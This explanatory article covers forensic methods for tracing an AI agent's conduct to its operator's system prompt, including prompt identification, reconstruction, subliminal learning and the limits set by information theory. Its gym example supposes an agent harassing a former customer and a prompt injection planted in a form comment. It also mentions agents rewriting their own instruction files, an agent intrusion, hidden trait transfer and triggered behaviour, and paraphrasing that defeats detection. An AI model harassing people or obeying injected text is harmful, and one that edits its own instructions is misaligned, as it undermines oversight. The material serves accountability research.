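# Can an AI agent's behavior be traced to its operator's instructions?

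## Operator instructions and the questions an investigator can ask

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It sends messages, browses websites, runs code and calls other software on somebody's behalf. The operator, the person or company that deploys the agent, steers it mainly through a set of written instructions, usually called the system prompt, that comes before every conversation or task. People who deal with the agent from outside rarely see those instructions, so if it harms them, they have little evidence beyond the harm itself.

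Researchers have begun to ask whether an outsider can infer an agent's instructions from its behavior. They look for traces, meaning statistical regularities in an agent's words or actions that depend on its system prompt. Some of the work comes from computer security, and some from stylometry, an older field that infers who wrote a text from measurable habits such as word frequencies and punctuation. The results are easy to misread, partly because researchers use the same terms for several different questions, and partly because a system prompt is only one of the things that shape what an agent does.

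### The parts of an agent

The lowest layer of an agent is the base model, the trained language model before any operator has added instructions. Most operators don't run the model themselves but send text to a vendor, a company that hosts it. The vendor returns the model's output and records the call against the operator's account. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines an agent as one base model plus one system prompt. This definition is sufficient for a chatbot that only converses, but agents that take actions have more parts.

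The model receives its input as a sequence of labeled messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, text from OpenAI is labeled "system" and text from the operator is labeled "developer". Three more labels mark the end user's requests, the model's own output and whatever other programs return. What most people call a system prompt is a developer message in OpenAI's vocabulary. The labels also determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules override the operator's, and the operator's override the user's. Output from tools has no authority by default, so a model that finds an order on a web page should ignore it. OpenAI conceded in the same document that its production models did not yet fully behave as intended. The company overhauled the document in October 2026 but kept the ranking. According to Newsroom America's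 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer.

A tool is a program that the model can call. The model generates a message addressed to the tool, the program runs, its result enters the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished. Everything the agent reads during this loop, whether a customer's email or a search result, enters the conversation in the same way and can affect what the model generates next.

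Many agents also keep files between sessions. One example is OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own machine, whose workings are public. Its *Agent runtime* documentation lists plain text files for operating instructions, persona and tone, a profile of the user, and long-term memory. At the start of a session, the program copies these files into the system prompt, truncating large ones. The agent's file-editing tools work in the same directory, so unless the operator restricts them, an agent can rewrite text that will later steer it. The prompt an investigator obtains may therefore differ from the one in force when the agent acted. There may also be no user request behind an action, since Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a wake-up, roughly every thirty minutes, in which the agent runs without anyone having written to it.

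### One act, several possible origins

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-retention agent that is instructed to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt works, and escalates into harassment. Suppose the operator is a chain of gyms, and a woman who canceled in January now gets a message every night about how she has let her trainer down. She has the messages, but they could have any of several origins.

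The gym's manager may have written "never accept a first refusal, and make them feel what they are giving up", or may have written only "reduce cancellations" and left the model to choose how. Most people would judge the manager differently in these two cases, although both instructions would be in the system prompt. The pressure could also have come from a user, such as a branch employee who gave the agent a list of lapsed members and typed "get these people back by Friday, whatever it takes".

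The behavior may also come from training. The base model may tend to push hard on any measurable goal, in which case a rival gym could have written a polite prompt and its agent would have sent much the same messages. Vendors now want models to fill gaps in their instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models should exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The better a model does this, the more of its conduct in those situations comes from training.

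A third party could have planted the behavior. Someone might have typed an instruction into the comment box of the gym's cancellation form, which the agent then read and obeyed. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Finally, the behavior could be due to chance. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt and customer record might produce a courteous note nine times and a cruel one the tenth.

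These origins combine. A vague goal, a persistent model and an unlucky random sample could each be necessary without any one being sufficient. An investigator therefore usually has to replace "what caused it?" with the narrower question of whether the messages would have come, or come as often, without a particular sentence in the prompt.

### Five questions

That is one question among five that an investigator might put about the gym's agent.

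| Name | Question | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which of several known prompts was in use? | The gym hands over three versions of its prompt. Which one was live that week? |
| Matching | Do two agents share a base model and prompt? | Former members of another gym get similar messages. Is it the same agent? |
| Reconstruction | What did the prompt say? | Did the instructions mention guilt? |
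| Causation | Did the prompt produce the act? | Would the messages have come without that line? |
| Account tracing | Whose account was it? | Which customer of the model vendor ran the agent? |

The research literature uses these terms inconsistently. White and colleagues use "attribution" for identification and "fingerprinting" for matching, while Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" for finding the responsible operator through the account. Readers will be misled if they treat a high score for attribution in the first sense as evidence about attribution in the second.

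Answering one question seldom answers another. If the two gyms bought the same ready-made agent from a consultant, a match between their agents is correct but isn't evidence of common ownership. White and colleagues, who have scammers in mind, treat a shared prompt and base model as a good proxy for a shared criminal organization. That seems fair for gangs that write their own scripts, but much less so for gangs that buy them. Identification has a different weakness, because it requires a list of candidates and samples from each. White and colleagues' method needs about a thousand labeled conversations for every pairing of model and prompt. If the true prompt isn't on the list, a classifier with no "none of these" option will name a wrong one.

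An investigator can fully reconstruct the operator's instructions without learning whether they caused the agent's behavior. The line about guilt may have been in the prompt but had no effect, while the text in the comment box caused the messages. Tracing the account identifies the gym chain but doesn't explain why the agent sent them. The gym could test causation without tracing anything because it already has the prompt. Its engineers could delete the line, rerun the agent many times on the same records, and count how often it still sends such messages.

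### Who can see what

The gym can run that test but the woman cannot, because different parties hold the evidence. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap.

The woman sees the messages, the sending addresses and the times. A company attacked by an agent would see more, such as network traffic and the commands the agent issued, but neither sees which vendor hosts the model or which account pays for it.

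While the vendor keeps its logs, it has the input and output of each model call, with a timestamp, a session number and an account. The system prompt is part of the input, so the vendor normally has its text. The vendor does not see what the agent did with the output, or what the operator's software did to incoming text before passing it along.

The operator controls the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software, and often has the most complete history. OpenClaw, for example, stores each agent's sessions in a database in that agent's own directory, so the person with the most to lose from the record also keeps it. Even the operator does not see everything. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI could insert system messages that developers did not know about and withhold the model's hidden reasoning from them.

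A 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, illustrates the gap. Chocron and colleagues report that Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. No one connected the attack to its source until the two investigations came together.

Investigators can link an agent to its operator through platform records, payment trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues agree that this works but consider it too slow for the number of incidents they expect. They propose planting distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and having the vendor search its logs for that text. The canary doesn't help if the operator runs an open model on its own hardware, because there are no vendor logs to search. An outsider without the vendor's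 cooperation has only the agent's words and actions as evidence.

### From disputed essays to shared models

The best-known statistical study of that problem concerns *The Federalist*, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to decide between the two men by counting words. Sentence length didn't help, because the two men averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Topic words such as "war" were risky to use, because their frequency depends more on the subject than on the writer. Small filler words worked, such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

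To weigh such counts, they used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. In their teaching example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, so a 2,000-word essay should contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, the probability of x uses when the average is λ is e^(−λ)λ^x/x!. Four uses then have probability 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favor. The starting odds are multiplied by this ratio. Someone who started at even odds should now give about 10 to 1 for Madison, and a historian who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still give about 100 to 1 for Hamilton.

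Ratios from independent words multiply, so thirty modest clues can produce enormous odds. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they lowered them to account for correlated words and other flaws in the model. More than forty years later, Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, judged their book on the subject still unequaled in some respects.

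The method does not carry over to agents unchanged. Hamilton's small verbal habits were his own, but an agent's come largely from its base model, which thousands of operators may share. White and colleagues could identify which of six base models was responding with 98 percent accuracy from a few turns of conversation. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a fairly small classifier recognized the model behind short political analyses even though each model was playing an assigned role. So the filler words that distinguished Madison from Hamilton mostly distinguish one vendor's model from another's. Two operators using the same model differ in what their prompts add, and much of that may be content, which Mosteller and Wallace distrusted as evidence. When White and colleagues had another model reword every reply, their matching method lost some accuracy but still worked,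 which they interpret as a sign that it relies more on content than on style. They had paired conversations on the same topic so that subject matter alone could not produce a match.

Tests of how well matching works when the base model is the same on both sides often report two measures, the AUC and the false positive rate. Suppose a test scores three true pairs, meaning conversations from the same agent, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false pairs at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Here the true pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The false positive rate is the share of false pairs that the test calls matches, and it depends on the cutoff chosen. A cutoff of 0.35 catches all three true pairs but also accepts one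 of the three false pairs, a false positive rate of 33 percent. A cutoff of 0.65 lowers that rate to zero but misses one true pair.

White and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 from a single pair of conversations and 0.94 from fifty conversations per agent, on prompts not used to train their system. At one cutoff, the fifty-conversation version identified 76.1 percent of true matches, with a false positive rate of 7.3 percent. A "match" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 (76.1 divided by 7.3), the same as the ratio for four uses of "also".

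A ratio of 10 is respectable evidence when there are two equally likely suspects. But if a thousand agents run on the same base model and exactly one of them wrote to the woman, the test would wrongly flag about 73 of the others. Any agent it flagged would have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being the right one.

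## What theory allows: how much of an instruction survives in the output

When a test has a likelihood ratio of only 10 and there are a thousand suspects, the natural next step is to collect more evidence. Whether that helps depends on how much information the outputs contain about the prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under ideal conditions, a model's responses uniquely identify the system prompt that produced them. The conditions of the proof show where real investigations fall short of this ideal.

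### Why the true prompt fits best

Suppose an investigator knows the base model and can compute p(y | x, s), the probability that the model gives response y to query x under system prompt s. The investigator collects responses produced under the operator's actual prompt, s*, and scores each candidate prompt s by its loss, the average of −log p(y | x, s) over the collection. A lower loss means that the candidate makes the observed responses more probable, so ranking prompts by loss is the same as ranking them by likelihood. Mosteller and Wallace used the same approach to choose between two possible authors, but here the candidates include every possible prompt.

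With unlimited data, the average becomes an expectation, written E, over responses drawn under s*. Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s*) splits it in two:

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s*)] + E[log (p(y | x, s*) / p(y | x, s))]

The left-hand term is the entropy of the responses, which measures how unpredictable they are to someone who knows the prompt. It does not depend on the candidate s. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log likelihood ratio in favor of the true prompt over the candidate. It is never negative, and is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. No candidate can therefore have a lower loss than s*.

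For example, suppose each message from the gym's agent either mentions the disappointed trainer or doesn't, and that 60 percent do under the true prompt. The true prompt's loss is then 0.673 (using natural logarithms), which equals the entropy and is the lowest possible loss. A candidate prompt that would produce a mention 50 percent of the time has a loss of 0.693, and one that would do so 90 percent of the time has a loss of 0.984. Any other prompt with a rate of 60 percent also has a loss of 0.673, so counting mentions can't distinguish it from the true prompt, no matter how many messages we have.

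For full text, Hu and colleagues rule out such ties with a result about the inside of the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. They treat the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This function is so smooth (real-analytic) that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. They construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. A model with random starting weights therefore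 has probability zero of giving both inputs the same hidden state, and they show that ordinary training cannot move the weights into the exceptional set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no two with the same hidden state.

Hu and colleagues extended this proof from hidden states to output probabilities. Different system prompts then give different probabilities for the next token, so only the correct prompt has a KL divergence of zero.

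### What the proof assumes

Few investigators could meet the proof's conditions. They would have to know the base model and be able to compute its probabilities. They would also need unlimited data, because the proof concerns the expected loss, which a finite sample can only estimate. The responses would have to be drawn directly from the model's distribution, without filtering and at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

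Violating the sampling condition can reverse the answer. Suppose the gym set the temperature to 0, so that the agent always takes the more likely option. If the true prompt leads the agent to mention the trainer 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, the agent would now do so in every message. An investigator who assumed a temperature of 1 would compute a loss of 0.511 for the true prompt and 0.105 for a candidate with a 90 percent rate, and would pick the wrong one however many messages came in. Hu and colleagues broke this condition in their own experiments. They discarded badly formatted answers and kept each model's default sampling settings, which for one model excluded all but the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

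### Hidden states and text

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the model's hidden states. It starts with the hidden state at the first token and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the process at the next position. On GPT-2 Small, an early, small model, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But it needs the hidden state at every position, which outsiders don't normally get.

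Output text is a much poorer record of the instruction. At each step the model converts its hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software then draws one token. The reader sees only that token, which reveals little about the probabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues note that methods for inferring prompts from generated text yield only approximate reconstructions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input built to approximate a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all.

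Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had already found examples. They generated 100 documents from a known prompt and searched for the prompt with the lowest loss on them, the same objective that Hu and colleagues analyze. One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." When asked to guess it from the documents, GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a string of broken words and stray Cyrillic with a divergence of 4.4, so an investigator using this criterion would choose the gibberish over GPT-4's guess.

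This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the original still scores zero. A divergence of 4.4 per document is large. If the investigator had both strings on a list, two documents would on average favor the original by more than 6,000 to 1. Identifying the original among known candidates can therefore be easy even when reconstructing it is hopeless, because the number of possible strings is enormous and the search settles on the first low-loss string it reaches.

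### How many observations it takes

Even with only two candidate prompts, an investigator has to know how much evidence is enough to tell them apart. Total variation distance (TV) is one way to measure how much two prompts differ. It is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two prompts. If one prompt produces the trainer remark in 50 percent of messages and the other in 60 percent, the TV for a single message is 0.1.

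Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to put a ceiling on every possible test that separates AI text from human text. Their theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies equally to the outputs of two prompts:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Passing a test's cutoff is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions, which are the true and false positive rates, can differ by at most TV. The formula is the area under the best ROC curve that this limit permits.

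With a TV of 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.595, barely above guessing, and a test that checks only whether one message contains the remark reaches 0.55. White and colleagues' fifty-conversation AUC of 0.94 requires a TV of at least 0.65 between the evidence from true pairs and from false ones. Avoiding false accusations requires even more. To catch 90 percent of true cases with a false positive rate of 1 percent, a test needs a TV of at least 0.89.

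These ceilings apply to whatever counts as one sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that an investigator may have many samples. If the TV for one sample is above zero, the TV for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows. The best possible test is the likelihood ratio test, and in their analysis the number of samples it needs grows as 1/TV², where TV is the value for one sample.

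The gym case shows what this means in numbers. Suppose the investigator knows that the agent makes the trainer remark in 50 percent of messages without the line about guilt and in 60 percent with it. Each message with the remark multiplies the odds that the line was there by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each message without it multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the line really was in the prompt, the average gain in log odds per message is

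0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

This is the KL divergence again, in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 corresponds to ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, so reaching it takes about 340 independent messages on average. At one message a night, the woman who canceled her membership would need eleven months to collect that many. With a thousand suspects, a ratio of 1,000 only brings the odds to about even.

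The result also varies a good deal by chance. After 340 messages, the log likelihood ratio averages 6.9, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The investigator would get a likelihood ratio below 25 about one time in six, and the evidence would favor the wrong conclusion about three times in a hundred.

The number of messages an investigator needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. If the line about guilt raised the rate from 50 to 90 percent, 19 messages would be enough. If it raised the rate only to 55 percent, the investigator would need nearly 1,400, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required. A line that doubled the rate of some rare act from 1 percent to 2 percent would take about 1,800 occasions, including those on which the agent did nothing, which outsiders seldom see. All these figures assume that the observations are independent. An agent that writes to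 the same person every night, with its earlier messages in its context, supplies less evidence per message than one that writes to strangers.

### From text to clicks

Many agents do most of their work through actions, and information theory limits how well those actions can be traced to a prompt. By the data processing inequality, processing an output without reference to the prompt can never increase the TV or KL divergence between the distributions that two prompts produce, and it usually reduces both.

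Suppose the gym's agent writes a page of reasoning about each customer and then clicks either "send reminder" or "close account". Outsiders see only the click. If a cruel prompt and a polite one both lead to "send reminder" 60 percent of the time, the KL divergence between their clicks is zero, and no number of clicks can tell the prompts apart, although one page of the reasoning might have. Even when the click rates differ, a choice between two buttons can at best halve the list of possible prompts, so an investigator with 1,000 equally likely prompts needs at least ten clicks, and far more if the agent's choices are partly random. Researchers have nonetheless tried to extract prompts from agents that operate graphical interfaces, and that work belongs with the other experiments on reconstruction.

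Rewording text is also a form of processing. Sadasivan and colleagues ran AI-written passages through a paraphrasing model, then tested them with DetectGPT, a program that detects AI text from the probabilities a model assigns to it. DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. Telling AI text from human text is a different task from telling which prompt produced a text, but an operator's software could reword an agent's messages in the same way.

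### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A hard test of the identifiability result needs a prompt whose content never shows in the output. Hu and colleagues found one in subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. The experimenters give a model, the teacher, a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask it only to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the numbers, without ever giving it the cat prompt. In many cases, the trained student names cats as its favorite animal much more frequently than it did before.

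Training the student lowers the same loss as in the proof by changing the weights while the prompt stays fixed. Hu and colleagues instead froze the weights and searched for the system prompt that best explained the numbers. Because a prompt is a string of separate tokens, it can't be improved by small continuous adjustments, and their method, SALVE, addresses this problem in stages.

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, which occupy the place where the tokens' own vectors would go. Gradient descent adjusts them over 2,500 steps until the model predicts the number lists as well as possible. The result works as a prompt but isn't text.
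2. It asks the same model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with readable sentences, though sometimes only with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.
3. To make this reliable, it builds the text one sentence at a time. It samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, puts all 64 extended drafts in the system prompt position, and measures their loss on 256 of the number lists. It keeps the best four, repeats this for up to 12 rounds, and returns the draft with the lowest loss.

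Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on data from each of four prompts, one each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One of the recovered prompts for cats described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The researchers gave seven other optimizers at least as much computation, and none produced a prompt that named the animal in any run. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words, recovered the right animal in 17 of 20 runs. The table shows a selection.

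| Prompt in place | Loss on new number lists | Runs naming the animal | How often the model then names the animal as its favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Recovered by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Recovered by LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| Recovered by GBDA (gradient-based) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Recovered by GCG (gradient-based) | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
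| Recovered by OPRO (a language model proposes prompts) | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |

The original prompt has the lowest loss, as the proof predicts, below even SALVE's. GBDA comes close to LARGO on loss, but its prompts are gibberish, much like the strings Melamed and colleagues found, and don't produce the preference. The figures also show that checking a prompt is much easier than finding one. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, about 60 tokens, or one or two lists of numbers, would be enough to favor the original prompt over no prompt by 1,000 to 1. Telling a cat prompt from a dog prompt would presumably take more tokens.

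A recovered prompt can be fluent but wrong. On the owl data, LARGO's best-scoring prompt was a well-written paragraph about the beauty and elegance of cats. An investigator without the original prompt would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Why numbers carry a preference

Researchers disagree about how this works. An early proposal was that certain number tokens and animal tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the effect persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it instead to "divergence tokens", which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes as the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking these during training mostly removes the effect.

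In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a student turns that signal into a love of cats. In their account, the cat prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher but left its system prompt in place, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Their account also explains why some traits fail to transfer. For four animals, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated preferences, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either.

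Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for a steering vector in students of prompted teachers and didn't find one. They attribute the transfer to accidental, meaningless connections in the weights that teacher and student share. In support, they added random noise to the weights of both, which made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. The conflict with Blank and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the teams mostly studied different models and built their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used the request "Tell me about" followed by an animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found strong transfer within clusters of similar traits. This is a problem for the noise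 account, because similar prompts wouldn't be expected to leave similar traces if the path from prompt to numbers were close to random.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the correction, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the prompts matched and in 12.9 percent when the test prompt was empty, against a baseline of 8.9 percent. However, LoRA can't be the only cause, because Hu and colleagues produced the effect without it, by training only the table that converts tokens into vectors.

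Much of this dispute is about student models, which an investigator doesn't need. SALVE usually named the animal even from data that left two Llama 3 students almost unchanged, so the numbers can contain a trace that a student doesn't pick up. The explanations do matter for how fragile the trace is. Blank and colleagues found that vectors taken from one model were of little use for predicting another model's numbers, which suggests that an investigator with the wrong base model would often find nothing. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, so software that sorted an agent's lists before sending them might destroy it too.

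A trace doesn't have to come from a prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's token probabilities for number sequences. The student answered in French to 23.5 percent of requests with female names and to none with male names, although no system prompt had mentioned French. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on numbers from teachers that they had biased with a steering vector instead of a prompt. In 22 of 108 runs, SALVE returned a prompt that correctly named the animal the teacher was biased toward, even though no operator had written that prompt.

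### What an outside investigator lacks

Hu and colleagues had 10,000 responses for each prompt, all generated under one unchanging instruction in reply to queries they had chosen. The gym's former member, getting one message a night, would need 27 years to collect that many. When the researchers diluted the data with numbers from an unbiased source, SALVE stopped identifying the animal at about the point where students stopped acquiring the preference. An agent that rewrites its own instruction files would dilute its record in a similar way.

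SALVE also needs the model's weights, to adjust the soft prompt, and the model's probabilities, to score each draft. A vendor has both, but a vendor that keeps logs can read the prompt there. The method would be most useful against an agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The investigator would still have to identify the model correctly, and the agent would have to answer thousands of questions.

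Instructions that show openly in the output are easier to recover. Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison with a prompt that told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7. OPRO, which has a language model read sample outputs and propose prompts, had failed in all 20 animal runs but recovered this instruction in all five runs. It used no gradients, but it still relied on the model's probabilities to score its proposals. Many of the instructions an investigator cares about are also meant to show, such as a gym manager's instruction that an agent make customers feel what they are giving up.

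## Experiments that tell agents apart by how they talk and act

An instruction about manner, such as "be cheerful" or "keep it short", should show in ordinary conversation, so an investigator can look for it without access to the model's weights or probabilities. In the main experiment on this, White and colleagues combined six base models with 40 system prompts to make 240 agents, and recorded about a thousand conversations with each, 240,000 in all.

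Another model, called the detective, played the other party and talked only about one of 70 assigned topics. Some were customer service topics, such as booking a flight, reporting a broken heater or canceling a gym membership. In others, one side tried to talk the other into a charity run or a vegetarian week. The detective never asked about the agent's instructions. It also didn't send the odd strings that security researchers use to make a model reveal itself, since a scammer reading the exchange would notice them.

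GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 of the prompts. Each describes a way of talking, such as warm, formal, Socratic or playful, in a few sentences. The prompt for a concise assistant includes the line "Give the shortest answer that still fully helps the user." For the other 20 prompts, the researchers made four variants of each of five originals: one with only the first and last sentences, two paraphrases, and a summary of at most two sentences.

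Prompts like these are probably easier to detect than many real ones. Each sets a whole personality, and none gives the agent a goal of its own, a fact to hide or a rule about whom to refuse. The gym's prompt might contain several pages on prices and opening hours and only one line about guilt. The experiment measures how easily a personality can be detected, so its results may be a poor guide to detecting a single line.

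### Choosing from a list of prompts

For identification, White and colleagues converted each agent's side of a conversation into numbers. About thirty of these are stylometric features. Suppose the gym's agent writes "We miss you! Dana kept your spot, and she's waiting..." The message has ten words, one exclamation mark, one comma, one contraction and one ellipsis, so each of those last four features has a value of 10 per 100 words. No word repeats, so the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) is 1. Other features record the average and spread of word and sentence lengths, and the share of words that are on a list of 47 function words, the kind of filler words that distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

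The remaining numbers, which are far more numerous, come from TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words. It scores a word by how often it occurs in a conversation and lowers the score if the word is common across all conversations, so "the" counts for little and "momentum" for a lot. The researchers did the same for short runs of characters, which capture word endings and punctuation habits. A ridge classifier then learns a weight for every number for each candidate, adds up the weighted numbers, and picks the candidate with the highest total. A penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to rely on a few words that happened to be frequent in the training data.

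The classifier used these features to reach the 98 percent accuracy on base models. It even distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same OpenAI model, with 95 percent accuracy.

Prompts were harder to identify, and the difficulty depended heavily on the base model. The table covers the 20 original prompts. The last column gives results for a different kind of classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained further on the task.

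| Base model | Choice between two prompts | Choice among 20, word and style features | Choice among 20, trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.1% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 91.4% | 37% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.9% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.3% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.5% | 20% | 4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 5% | 5% |

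White and colleagues report an average of 91.4 percent for a choice between two prompts, but in their own breakdown that figure is for Qwen alone. The average across the six models is 87 percent.

For the easiest model, the drop in accuracy from two candidates to 20 is about as large as expected. A classifier that picks the right candidate over each of 19 others 97.1 percent of the time would pick it over all of them 57 percent of the time if its errors were independent. For the three hardest models, the trained language model did no better than guessing, but simple word and style features did about four times better than guessing, so there was a trace that the language model missed.

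The prompts, topics and features were the same throughout, so the spread in the table must come from the base models. Some models change their replies a good deal when told to be playful, and others barely do. An investigator who can't tell two candidate prompts apart has therefore learned little, unless tests on the same base model show that the prompts can normally be told apart.

The classifier distinguished an original prompt from its short summary with nearly 99 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 80 percent when the alternative was a paraphrase or a version that kept only the first and last sentences. If the gym's three versions of its prompt differ only in wording, a classifier may well be unable to identify which one was in use. That may not matter much to the woman who got the messages, because "make them feel what they are giving up" and "remind them of what they will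 lose" reflect about equally on the manager.

Stylistic features that identify an agent in one kind of text may not identify it in another. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 14 stylometric features across 45,000 texts by humans and eight language models, in five domains. Only a few features, mainly entropy and vocabulary variety, consistently separated AI from human writing. The usefulness of the rest depended on the model and the domain. Telling apart the outputs of different prompts is harder than telling AI from human writing, so a classifier that learned a prompt's style from support chats might well fail on the same agent's emails.

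### Matching agents that the system has never seen

Nobody has a list of every prompt that scammers use, so White and colleagues also trained a cross-encoder, a model that reads two transcripts together and outputs the probability that the same agent produced both. A simpler alternative, the bi-encoder, compresses each transcript into a vector separately and then measures how close the two vectors are. In a cross-encoder, the words of one transcript can affect how the model represents the words of the other, so the model can detect specific parallels, such as two agents that both end every reply with a question.

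The researchers trained it on 75,600 labeled pairs from 15 of the original prompts. They tested it on 8,400 pairs from the remaining five, which describe tactful, motivational, reflective, playful and adaptive assistants. Both members of every pair had the same topic and base model, so only the prompt could differ.

From a single pair of conversations, the cross-encoder reached an AUC of 0.768. Counting the words that two transcripts share reached 0.59, the best classifier built on word and style features reached 0.68, and the best bi-encoder reached 0.752, so most of the gain came from using a trained encoder of some kind. At the cutoff that White and colleagues quote, comparing one pair of conversations catches 36.7 percent of true matches with a false positive rate of 9.5 percent, so a "match" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 4.

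Using more conversations per agent raised the AUC, to 0.83 with five and 0.943 with fifty. If each pair of conversations were independent evidence and the scores were normally distributed, five pairs would give about 0.95, so fifty real pairs were worth roughly five independent ones. This is probably because some errors repeat across conversations. If a reflective assistant and a tactful one sound alike in one conversation, they will probably sound alike in the others. There were also only five test prompts, so a different five could have given a noticeably different result however many conversations the researchers recorded.

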